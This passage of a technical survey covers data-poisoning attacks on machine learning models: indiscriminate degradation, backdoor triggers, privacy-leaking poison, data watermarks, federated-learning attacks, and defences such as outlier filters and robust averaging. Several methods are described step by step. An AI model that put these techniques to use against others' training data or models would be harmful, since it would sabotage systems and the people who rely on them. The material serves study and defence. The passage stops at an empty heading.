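# Poisoning attacks for denial of service, user concealment and fingerprinting in machine learning

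## What poisoning is and what an attacker can want from it

A poisoning attack deliberately changes a machine learning model's training data or training updates to alter how the trained model behaves. An evasion attack instead changes the inputs to a model that has already been trained. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

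The best-known poisoning attacks aim for targeted misclassification, which means making a model err on inputs the attacker chose beforehand. For example, a luggage scanner might pass one particular suitcase. Attackers can have other goals. Denial-of-service poisoning makes a model useless or too costly to run. Concealment hides a person or an intruder from a model. A mark or fingerprint later shows which data somebody trained on, or whose model somebody copied. "Attacker" is the technical term for whoever does the altering, and for these other goals it is often a photographer, artist or writer whose work somebody collected without asking.

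### How a model learns

A training set $D$ is a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the name of the person in it or an email with the label "spam". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. A loss function gives each of the model's answers a low score if it is right and a high score if it is wrong. Training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over $D$.

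The search goes in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Every example in the batch adds its own gradient to the sum. An altered example therefore pulls the parameters somewhere they would otherwise not have gone, and it pulls again each time training comes round to it.

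Most of a neural network works as a feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. A small final part, the classifier, turns the list into an answer. Good feature extractors take a lot of data to train, so many developers download one and train only the classifier on their own examples, a practice called fine-tuning. Training from scratch instead starts every parameter at a random value. A poisoner may know a public feature extractor in advance, but can only guess at one that has yet to be trained from scratch.

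Training relies on future inputs resembling the training data. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption. They see the central problem of secure learning as what to do when an attacker breaks it.

### Two nested problems

The attacker cannot set the parameters directly. They can only choose some poison, a set of records $D_p$, and let the victim train. That makes poisoning an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

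$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; G(\theta^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, on the clean data plus the poison. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice of poison, scored by a goal $G$ that depends on the parameters training ends with. $\mathcal{C}$ stands for the limits on the attacker: how many records they control and how far they may alter each one. (An attacker who alters existing records instead of adding new ones also removes the originals from $D$.) Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, use this form for attacks on general accuracy, but nothing in it depends on that goal. Changing $G$ gives a different attack:

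- To raise error in general, $G$ is the model's average loss on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with.
- To raise computing cost, $G$ is the energy or time the model spends per input, less a penalty for any accuracy lost.
- To hide one user, $G$ is the loss on unaltered photographs of that user, again with a penalty if the model gets worse at recognising everyone else.
- To leave a detectable trace, $G$ is the score of some statistical test on the trained model, and what counts is the gap between that score and the score of a model that never saw the marked data.

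The penalties are there because the last three attackers usually want the victim to keep using the model, so they try to preserve the accuracy that an attacker who wants general error tries to destroy.

Solving the nested problem exactly is infeasible for a large network because every candidate poison would need its own training run, so researchers approximate. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) compared several shortcuts for targeted misclassification. One older attack, MetaPoison, simulates a few of the victim's training steps and adjusts the poison by working backwards through them. By their count, this takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training set. Another shortcut, feature collision, freezes a feature extractor and alters the poison until its features match those of the target. It takes little computation and suits fine-tuning, but it mostly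 fails when the victim trains from scratch.

In Geiping and colleagues' own method, the attacker computes the gradient that would teach the model the wrong answer on the target, then alters the poison images until their combined gradient points the same way, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. They proved that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, each step the victim takes to fit the poisoned data also reduces the attacker's loss. They optimised the alignment at only one setting of the parameters, so whether it persists has to be tested by experiment.

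The researchers altered 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a mid-sized network on it from scratch. They tested ten random targets with eight fresh models each. Gradient alignment gave the target the attacker's label in 90% of runs, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for feature collision. Poisoning ImageNet, which has more than a million images, took under four hours on one graphics processor with gradient alignment, compared with an estimated 500 days or more with MetaPoison.

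### Clean labels, backdoors and stand-in models

The images in those experiments were clean-label poison, which means they had been altered but still looked correctly labelled to a human. In the ImageNet tests, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale was often enough. Clean labels make an attack harder to spot, but attackers often have to use them because somebody else assigns the labels. NIST gives the example of malware research, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus software labels it.

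A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, string or pattern the attacker chooses. In the early demonstration that popularized the idea, the attacker added digital stickers to pictures of stop signs and changed the pictures' labels. The trained network classified ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassified those with stickers. The attacker has to poison the training data and also put the trigger in an input when the model is in use, but doesn't have to decide in advance which input to corrupt.

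Most attackers never see the victim's model. They design the poison on a surrogate model, a stand-in that they train or download themselves, and hope that the effect carries over. How well it does depends on how alike the two are. Geiping and colleagues made poison on one type of network and tried it on three, each time altering 1% of CIFAR-10 by at most 8 steps of brightness. It worked in 45% of trials on the same type, in 36% on a similar one and in 8% on an older and quite different design. When they used six surrogates, two of each type, the 8% became 35%. (In work on stolen models "surrogate" has another meaning, namely the thief's copy.)

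### Integrity, availability and privacy

Well before neural networks became dominant, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by whether they affect training, how specific they are, and which security goal they violate, integrity or availability. An integrity attack gets something hostile past the system as harmless. An availability attack causes so many errors of every kind that people can no longer use the system.

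Their 2010 paper illustrates both with a spam filter that keeps retraining on new mail. In an integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that only counts words, so a filter that has learned to accept the harmless message will also accept the pitch. In an availability attack, the attacker sends spam containing many words from normal correspondence, until the filter blocks normal correspondence too. A merchant might do this to block a competitor's incoming orders.

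Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy as a third heading in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), an overview from the same Berkeley circle. This heading covers attacks that extract confidential information from a model, which they noted the original scheme had left out. NIST still uses the three headings. For some years, though, the privacy heading had little to do with poisoning, and Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no poisoning attack aimed at privacy.

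*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) supplied one in the same year. Its attacker adds poison so that the trained model leaks facts about other people's records. The paper explains the idea with a simple classifier that labels an input by majority among its $k$ nearest training examples, where $k$ is odd. To find out whether a certain record was in the training set, the attacker adds $k-1$ copies of it, half with the right label and half with a wrong one, and then one near-copy with the wrong label. If the record was there, it and the copies are the $k$ nearest examples, and the right label has the majority. If it was not, the near-copy takes its place and the wrong label wins, so a single query reveals whether the record was present. Adding many correctly labelled copies would be useless, because the model would then give the right label in either case.

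The attack can't achieve such certainty against neural networks, but its effect is still large. With eight poison records in CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues detected 59% of the images that were in the training set, up from 7% without poison, while wrongly flagging one absent image in a thousand. With 64 poisoned sentences in a text collection, they cut the median number of guesses needed to recover a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. The attacker in these tests could add conspicuous records, so these results are a worst case.

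The old categories fit the newer goals unevenly. Denial of service is an availability attack almost by definition. A person who escapes a face recogniser has caused a false negative, which makes concealment an integrity attack, even though the person wants privacy. Marks fit worst, because the marked model works normally and the data's owner learns only that somebody trained on certain records. NIST classifies that kind of discovery, called membership inference, as a privacy compromise. On that reading, a mark in a dataset is a membership test that the owner prepared in advance on their own records.

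### Goals beyond misclassification

After stating their own aim, Geiping and colleagues mention in passing that other goals "can include denial-of-service ..., concealment of users ..., or introduction of fingerprint information". The ellipses replace citations of four works, which make an odd set. For denial of service they cite Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), which is mainly about defence, and Shen, Zhu and Ma's *TensorClog* (2019), which adds imperceptible changes to users' data so that networks trained on it are less accurate. For concealment they cite Shan, Wenger and colleagues' *Fawkes* (2020), which presents software that alters people's photographs before they post them, so that face recognisers learn the wrong features.

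*Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) describes a way to fingerprint a model after standard training, without poisoning its training data. The method searches for inputs on which the model and its copies give the same peculiar answer, while independently trained models answer differently. Lukas and colleagues define watermarking as embedding an identifying code in a model and fingerprinting as extracting one, so only watermarking can be a form of poisoning.

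*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) surveys several other aims of poisoning. One is to make a model less fair across a population, as in an attack by Solans, Biggio and Castillo. Another is to promote a product by using fake accounts whose ratings push it up the recommendations that real customers see.

| Goal | What $G$ measures | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
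| General error | Loss on ordinary inputs | A competitor or saboteur; an owner who wants scraped data to be worthless |
| Useless text | Share of answers that are gibberish or refusals | A saboteur |
| Computing cost | Energy or time per input, at about the same accuracy | Someone who wants a service slow or expensive |
| Hiding a person | Errors on unaltered photographs of that person | The person |
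| Hiding an intruder | Share of intrusions that a detector passes | An intruder planning ahead |
| Data watermark | Strength of a trace in models trained on the data | A dataset's owner, an artist, a writer |
| Leaking private data | Success at inferring other people's training records | A snooper; a partner in joint training |
| Unfairness | Gap in error between groups | Someone hostile to a group or to the model's operator |
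| Promotion | How often a recommender shows an item | A seller |

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker is in the weakest position when they can only publish data and wait for others to scrape it. They control the content of their own pictures or pages, but not whether a crawler collects them, what else goes into the dataset, or what kind of model is trained on it. Nearly everyone who poisons in self-defence is in this position.

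An attacker who contributes records directly is in a slightly stronger position, because they know where the data is going. They might do this by sending mail to a spam filter, rating products on a shopping site or talking to a chatbot that learns from its users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements this way in 2016.

Federated learning gives each participant more power. Many devices or organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Each computes an update to the parameters on its own records and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates from all participants. A malicious participant chooses their data, their labels and the update itself, which need not come from any data, but they see only a small part of the training set. Goldblum and colleagues point out that using cryptography to hide each participant's update from the server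 protects privacy but also stops the server from screening updates for poison.

A contractor who trains a model for a client controls the whole training process, and the client never learns what data was actually used. But the client will normally check the finished model's accuracy, so Cinà and colleagues rule out attacks that raise general error in this setting. A backdoor passes this check, and so does sponge poisoning, which leaves accuracy about the same but makes the model run slower or use more energy.

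Last, an attacker can publish a finished model for others to download. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call both this and outsourced training model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning, where the victim does the training. They object that researchers call both kinds simply "poisoning", although the techniques and dangers differ considerably. A developer who watermarks their own model has the same full control over training, but uses it for a legitimate purpose.

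### One photo collection, three attacks

Suppose a photo-sharing site hosts 10,000 portraits, 100 each of 100 people, and a company scrapes them all to train a face recogniser. If none of the portraits are poisoned, the recogniser identifies the right person in 95% of new photographs.

The site's operator wants to make the scraped collection useless, and alters all 10,000 portraits before publishing them. Success is measured by how far accuracy falls on new, unaltered photographs of everybody. A fall to around 1%, the rate of blind guessing among a hundred names, would be complete success. A fall to 80% would be a minor problem that the company might fix with other data. If the operator instead wanted to increase the time or energy needed to process each photograph, accuracy should stay near 95% while that time or energy goes up.

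Now suppose the operator does nothing and one of the hundred people, Ana, alters her own 100 portraits. She succeeds if the recogniser gives somebody else's name or none when shown a new, unaltered picture of her, perhaps from a street camera. Errors on the altered portraits don't help her. Even if the recogniser gets her wrong every time, its overall accuracy only drops from 95% to about 94%, and the company may well not notice. Unaltered pictures of her that friends have posted make it harder for her to succeed.

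An operator who uses a fingerprint wants proof of scraping. They secretly pick one faint pattern at random from a list of 1,000 and add it to 500 portraits. Later they show the company's recogniser test pictures carrying each of the 1,000 patterns. If it reacts most strongly to the secret one, they have evidence. A recogniser that was not trained on the portraits would react most strongly to that pattern by chance one time in a thousand, which is the test's false accusation rate. The test must also detect recognisers that were trained on the portraits, even if the company cropped or compressed them first. Accuracy should stay at 95% for everyone, including Ana. The operator cannot both ruin the collection and mark it, because a company is unlikely to deploy a recogniser that is right 1% of the time, which would leave the operator with nothing to test.

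## Lowering a model's accuracy by adding bad training records

An attacker uses indiscriminate poisoning to raise a model's error across ordinary inputs. The site operator in the photo example could alter every portrait in the collection, producing what researchers call unlearnable examples. Most attackers can only send mail, open an account or upload a file, so they control a small share of the training records. Researchers therefore study how much error an attacker can cause with 1% or 3% of the training set. That is often enough to cause a lot of error in spam filters and other simple classifiers. Large neural networks have mostly lost a few points of accuracy, except when researchers gave the attacker unusual access.

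### Spam full of ordinary words

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure". It gives each word a score based on how often the word occurs in each kind of mail. If the word $w$ occurs in a share $s(w)$ of the spam in the training set and a share $h(w)$ of the legitimate mail, the score is

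$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

SpamBayes scores words near 1 if they are typical of spam and near 0 if they are typical of legitimate mail. It pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, then classifies a new message by combining the scores of up to 150 of the message's most informative words.

The attacker sends spam with a whole dictionary in the body. The victim correctly labels each message as spam, which adds one to the spam count of every word in the dictionary. In a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word like "quarterly" that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message has a spam score of 1/21, or about 0.05. After 101 dictionary messages, the word occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.83. Scores also rise for words that occur in hundreds of legitimate messages, but by less.

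A word's score depends only on its own counts, and raising that score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack message therefore contains every word that the victim's correspondents might use. Nelson and colleagues approximated this message with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and then with the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 10,000 messages in the training set, half of them spam, about a hundred attack messages containing the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. At that point most people would switch the filter off or keep searching their spam folder for lost mail, and either way they would see more spam, which may be what the attacker wanted.

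The attack messages are very long, so 1% of the messages contains far more than 1% of the words. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

The same researchers proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests each message before training on it. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, once with the new message and once without, counts the mistakes each version makes on 50 others, and repeats this with five different samples. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those numbers caught every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The defence failed against spam designed to block one particular future email, because that harm may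 not show up in tests on mail the victim already has.

### Moving one training point uphill

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so an attacker can easily guess the most damaging message. Many classifiers weigh all the features of an input together, so the attacker has to calculate which record would do the most damage. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how to calculate this record for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts a boundary between two classes and leaves as wide a gap as it can on both sides. Let $f(x)$ be positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The SVM's loss on an example is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary and outside the gap.

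The two-level problem now has a single unknown, the position $x_c$ of one poison point with a fixed wrong label. The attacker wants to maximise the loss on a validation set, a separate sample of $m$ ordinary examples:

$$\max_{x_c} \; L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM that results from training on the clean data plus the poison point. The attack goes as follows:

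1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Calculate the direction in which moving the point would raise the validation loss fastest.
4. Move the point a small fixed distance in that direction and return to step 2, stopping once the loss hardly rises any more.

This is gradient ascent. It works like ordinary training, except that it raises the loss instead of lowering it and adjusts a training record instead of the model's parameters. Step 3 is the hard part because the poison point affects the validation loss through the boundary that training produces. Biggio and colleagues used a property of trained SVMs to avoid retraining for every direction the attacker might try. The examples lying exactly on the edge of the gap satisfy $1 - y f(x) = 0$. When the poison point moves a tiny distance, the boundary has to shift so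 that these equations still hold, which gives a set of linear equations for how the boundary responds. The linear equations are valid only while the same examples stay on the edge, so the attacker moves the point in small steps.

They tried the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set, with 100 training images. In their example runs, one poison image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping one label at random raised the error much less. The attack also visibly changed the poison image. For instance, a 7 labeled "1" straightened at the bottom until it looked more like a 1.

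This attacker knew the whole training set, which was tiny, so the result is close to a worst case. However, the damage to a linear SVM kept growing as the poison point moved away from the real data, and the researchers had to limit how far it could go. A defender can also impose such a limit.

### What an outlier filter can guarantee

Limiting how far points can lie from the clean data limits how far poison can shift an estimated mean. Suppose 97 clean points are at 0 and 3 poison points are at distance $R$. The estimated mean is $3R/100$, so with no limit on $R$ the attacker can put it wherever they like. If the defender discards every point more than 10 units from 0, the poison can shift the mean by at most 0.3, even if all three poison points survive. The defender doesn't have to identify the poison, but this filter also discards any genuine points that lie far out.

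Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out the same kind of limit for classifiers. Their defender discards every record outside a permitted region $\mathcal{F}$ and trains on the rest. A record $x$ with label $y$ has to pass two tests, which compare it with $\mu_y$, the average of its class, and $\mu_{-y}$, the average of the other class:

$$\|x - \mu_y\| \le r_y \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\langle x - \mu_y,\; \mu_y - \mu_{-y} \rangle| \le s_y$$

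The "sphere" test on the left limits a record's distance from its class average in any direction. The "slab" test on the right limits this distance only along the line between the two class averages, since movement along that line matters most for telling the classes apart. The attacker knows the defence and the $n$ clean records $D_c$, and may add $\epsilon n$ poison records. Poison records outside $\mathcal{F}$ have no effect.

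To bound the damage, they first assumed that the average loss on new inputs is close to the average loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable with enough data and a suitably restrained model. A loss is never negative, so including the poison's loss can only increase the total. The model's loss on clean data is therefore at most the loss on everything it trained on, divided by $n$. Training minimises that total. So the attacker can achieve at most

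$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; \min_{\theta} \; \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

where $L$ is the summed loss. $M$ is still hard to compute, but an attacker who could choose the poison after seeing the parameters would do at least as well. Against fixed parameters the best choice is simple: put all the poison on whichever permitted record has the highest loss. This gives

$$M \le \min_\theta U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta;\, D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta;\, x, y)$$

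where $\ell$ is the loss on one record. The last term has the same form as $0.03R$, a share of poison multiplied by the worst that one permitted record can do. Any choice of $\theta$ gives a valid upper bound on $M$, so the defender can simply look for a low one.

Steinhardt and colleagues computed this bound with an algorithm that also produces an attack. In each round, the algorithm finds the permitted record with the highest loss under the current parameters, adds it to the attack, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. It returns the poisoned records and the lowest value of $U$ it found, which is the bound. They proved that the gap between the bound and the loss the attack achieves shrinks towards zero on large datasets if the loss is convex, so that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The argument also assumes that the filter doesn't remove much important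 clean data. The calculation needs the clean data, so a defender would use it to test a filter at the design stage, before any data has been poisoned.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first tested a filter that used the true class averages, which a real defender would not know. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s and on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, no attempted attack raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews labelled positive or negative, 3% poison got past the same type of filter and raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

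The digits are harder to attack because the 1s and 7s lie far apart relative to the spread of each class. The reviews have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most of those words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. These extra features enlarge the permitted region without separating the two classes, which gives an attacker plenty of room to place bad records. On the reviews, the upper bound was also well above the damage the attack did, so a better attack might exist.

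A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison. In the example of the mean, suppose the filter keeps points within $r$ of the estimated average. Three poison points in a hundred pull that average slightly towards themselves, so they can sit at $r/0.97$ and shift it by $0.031r$ instead of $0.03r$. With thirty in a hundred, the shift is $0.43r$ instead of $0.3r$. The image experiments showed a similar pattern: the digits were still safe with up to 5% poison, but with 30% the attack drove the error to 40%. The poison had moved one class average and so turned the line used by the slab test, and the test then let through records far on the wrong side.

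### Getting past the filter

A year later, the same three researchers attacked the sphere and slab tests and three other filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). The first of the added filters discards records that a model trained on all the data fits badly, the second discards records that don't follow the data's main patterns of variation, and the third discards records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Each of the five filters removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

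The nearest-neighbour filter was easy to evade, because poison records placed together have close neighbours and don't look isolated. The researchers proved that against a two-class SVM, two distinct records, copied as often as the budget allows, can do as much harm as any more scattered set. The sphere and slab tests are harder to evade because a few per cent of poison hardly moves a class average. The attack treats those tests as fixed limits. It moves the poison by gradient ascent, as Biggio's attack does, and returns any record that leaves the permitted region to the nearest permitted point.

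Another of their attacks first chooses "decoy" parameters that fit the training data well but do badly on the test data, then looks for poison that will make training produce those parameters. The poison fits the decoy model well, so a defender can't remove it by discarding the records with the highest loss.

With 3% poison, these attacks raised the error on the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email from 3% to 24%, and on IMDB from 12% to 29%, despite the filters. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested evaded the filters. The classifier separating 1s from 7s again resisted poisoning, at least against the attack in this family that uses gradient ascent, which agrees with the earlier guarantee. These results are for linear classifiers and an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The filters were also automatic. A person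 reading the poisoned emails might well have noticed something strange, but few organisations can read their whole training set.

*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) proposed a filter for neural networks that relies on most of the data being clean. The defender trains a model on all the data, then sorts the records by the probability the model assigns to each record's own label. They find the point where this probability rises most steeply, discard the records below it and retrain, repeating the process until the result stabilizes. This needs far less computation than Reject On Negative Impact, which has to retrain for every record.

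Müller and colleagues tested their filter on seven datasets with 100 to 300 training records each. With 10% poison, the stronger of their two attacks lowered a small network's accuracy from 96% to 88% on average. Compared with earlier filters, theirs at least halved the rates of missed poison and wrongly discarded clean records. But it looks for records with labels to which the model assigns low probability, and the decoy attack produces poison that the trained model fits well. They tested the filter only against randomly flipped labels and an attack that uses gradients to adjust the poison, so their results don't show whether it would stop an attacker who plans for it.

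### Why deep networks are harder to degrade

Koh and colleagues found that more regularisation could make their classifiers easier to attack, even though it penalises extreme parameters so that no single record has much influence. A strongly regularised model can't fit both a few strange records and the clean data, so it loses some accuracy on the clean data. By contrast, a large neural network can probably memorise a small number of bad records while changing little elsewhere, which would help explain why early attacks on networks did so badly.

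The attacker's calculations are also harder, because the equations that predict how an SVM's boundary will respond depend on convexity, and a network's loss isn't convex. Many older methods also produce poison one record at a time, which takes too long for a training set of tens of thousands. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) sped this up by training a second network to turn clean images into poison, thousands at a time. Each step of the attack accounts for how the victim's parameters would change in response, and the simulated victim gets 20 training steps for each step by the attacker. The poison images keep their original labels. They then trained a new victim from scratch on the clean data plus 3% poison.

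| Victim and data | Clean accuracy | Points lost to flipped labels | Points lost to an earlier gradient-based attack | Points lost to the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
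| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and ResNet-18 is a widely used deep network. The earlier attack in the table is back-gradient for MNIST and MetaPoison for CIFAR-10. Back-gradient took 2,153 hours to lower the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.09 points, while the new attack took 75 hours to lower it by 1.11 points.

Losing 5.54 points of accuracy doubles ResNet-18's error, from about 5% to 10.6%. That would matter to whoever runs the model, but the classifier would still work. The attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and the attacker had to know the training data, the model and the training procedure. Lu and colleagues also found that two older attacks grew weaker as the training set grew, even with the share of poison fixed at 3%. Results from 100 training images, like those of Biggio and colleagues,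 are therefore weak evidence about models trained on large datasets.

In a 2023 follow-up, Lu, Kamath and Yu calculated a threshold for this kind of attack, the share of the data that poison must exceed to push training to certain target parameters. They still described existing attacks as relatively ineffective against modern architectures.

Attacks have been weak so far but could become stronger, and the 2017 bound doesn't apply to neural networks because it requires a convex loss. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. They start from a set of parameters that poisoned training could produce and derive limits on how badly the model could perform. They demonstrated the method on energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving data.

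### Poison that copies a malicious gradient

The attackers described so far prepare their poison before training starts. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied an attacker who could make new poison at every training step.

The idea comes from distributed training, where a server averages the participants' gradients. A single malicious participant who knows the other gradients can set the average to any value. With 100 participants, they multiply the average they want by 100, subtract the sum of the other 99 gradients, and send the result. It was less clear whether someone who can send only images could do something similar. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and a network usually has many more parameters, so most gradients may have no image that produces them.

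In the experiments, the attacker knows the model's current parameters but can't see the batch of clean images used at each step. They estimate the clean images' gradients from their own sample of similar images, and use the estimates to calculate a malicious gradient. They then adjust the poison images until the gradient those images produce is as close as possible to the malicious one, keeping every pixel within the normal range. This last step, called gradient inversion, was previously used as a privacy attack to reconstruct someone's training images from the gradient they sent.

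The most effective malicious gradient came from an older attack called Little is Enough:

$$g^{\text{atk}} = g - z\sigma$$

Here $g$ is the attacker's estimate of the average honest gradient, $\sigma$ is how much honest gradients vary in each coordinate, and $z$ is a number the attacker picks to disturb the combined update as much as possible.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data, with four runs for each setting. Under plain gradient descent, poisoning 1% of each batch caused three of the four runs to diverge. Such an attack can reduce a ten-class model's accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. The researchers describe it as the first data poisoning attack to make a neural network completely useless with a minority of poisoned records.

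The attack was much less effective against Adam, a popular training method that rescales each update. With 20% poison, the best accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.1%, and the model took 22 passes through the data to reach it instead of 4. Slowing training can itself be an attack when it raises the victim's computing costs. Attackers who could send gradients directly reduced the same Adam-trained network to random guessing with 1% poison. Poisoned images are therefore less effective than poisoned gradients, though both can ruin a model under some conditions. The attack was weaker still when the poison had to stay close to real images, and a small vision transformer, a different type of network, was harder to attack. Stopping training early also limited the damage.

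An attacker who can read the model's parameters and insert images at every step has far more access than someone who posts pictures online. Bouaziz and colleagues call this set-up impractical for now. Their findings don't contradict the 2022 results, where the attacker could add poison only once, before the victim trained the model from scratch.

### Federated learning and robust averaging

Participants in federated learning come closest to having that access, since the server sends them the current model in every round. In the standard method, the server combines the clients' parameters $\theta_{i,t}$ in proportion to how much data each client holds:

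$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{i} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|} \, \theta_{i,t}$$

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* that studies have found malicious clients to be a more serious threat when they tamper with these parameters than when they only train on bad records. They describe an attack by Xie and colleagues that makes the combined update point away from the direction that would reduce the loss, so that training increases it. They also report that the original version of Little is Enough could ruin a model trained on MNIST when 15% of the clients were malicious.

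The usual defence replaces the plain average with one that ignores suspicious updates. In MultiKrum, the server sets $f$, the share of malicious participants to withstand. For each of the $n$ updates, it adds up the squared distances to the $n(1-f)-2$ nearest others, then averages the $n(1-f)-2$ updates with the lowest totals. Suppose nine honest clients each send a number between 0.9 and 1.1, and an attacker sends −100. The plain average is about −9. With $n = 10$ and $f = 0.1$, MultiKrum keeps seven of the honest values and returns about 1.

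If the attacker sends 0.95 instead, MultiKrum may well keep it. The effect on one parameter is tiny, but a network has many parameters, and the attacker can shift all of them in every round. Little is Enough works this way, so its malicious gradient stays fairly close to the average of the honest gradients.

Bouaziz and colleagues measured both cases with $f = 0.1$. When 5% of the gradients were malicious and pointed in the direction that increases the loss, the network's best accuracy was 63.2% with MultiKrum and 10% with a plain average. Under the Little is Enough attack, accuracy with MultiKrum was 41.7% with 1% malicious gradients and 15.0% with 5%. MultiKrum also accepted about 92% of the poison images that imitated Little is Enough when they made up 1% of the data, and at 5% these images drastically reduced the model's accuracy.

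In practice, clients' data differ, which makes the server's job harder still. One person's phone may hold mostly pictures of cats and another's mostly receipts, so honest updates vary widely and a malicious one is harder to detect. Bouaziz and colleagues cite a theorem by El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2023) that limits how accurate any robust average can be, and the limit gets worse as clients' data become more varied and models get larger.

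The practical threat depends on how many clients an attacker can control. Many demonstrations assumed a large share, such as 15% in the MNIST attack above and between 10% and 40% in a study of flipped labels that Liang and colleagues describe. For a keyboard app that trains on a million phones, 15% means taking over 150,000 phones. Bouaziz and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 in which Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that data poisoning does limited harm and that calculating poison by gradient takes too much computation. Those conclusions fit an app with a million users better than a group of ten hospitals training a model together, where one dishonest member is 10% of the clients.

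## Altering published data so that models learn nothing useful from it

An attacker who adds 3% bad records to a training set usually lowers a deep network's accuracy by a few percentage points. A data owner who alters every record before publishing it can lower it far more, even if nobody can see the alterations. On CIFAR-10, researchers have cut a network's accuracy from about 95% to 6% this way. Others have since recovered most of the lost accuracy, sometimes just by saving the pictures as JPEG files.

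The altered pictures are clean-label poison, usually with each pixel changed by at most 8 brightness steps. The accuracy figures below are for unaltered test pictures. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy.

### Stalling training

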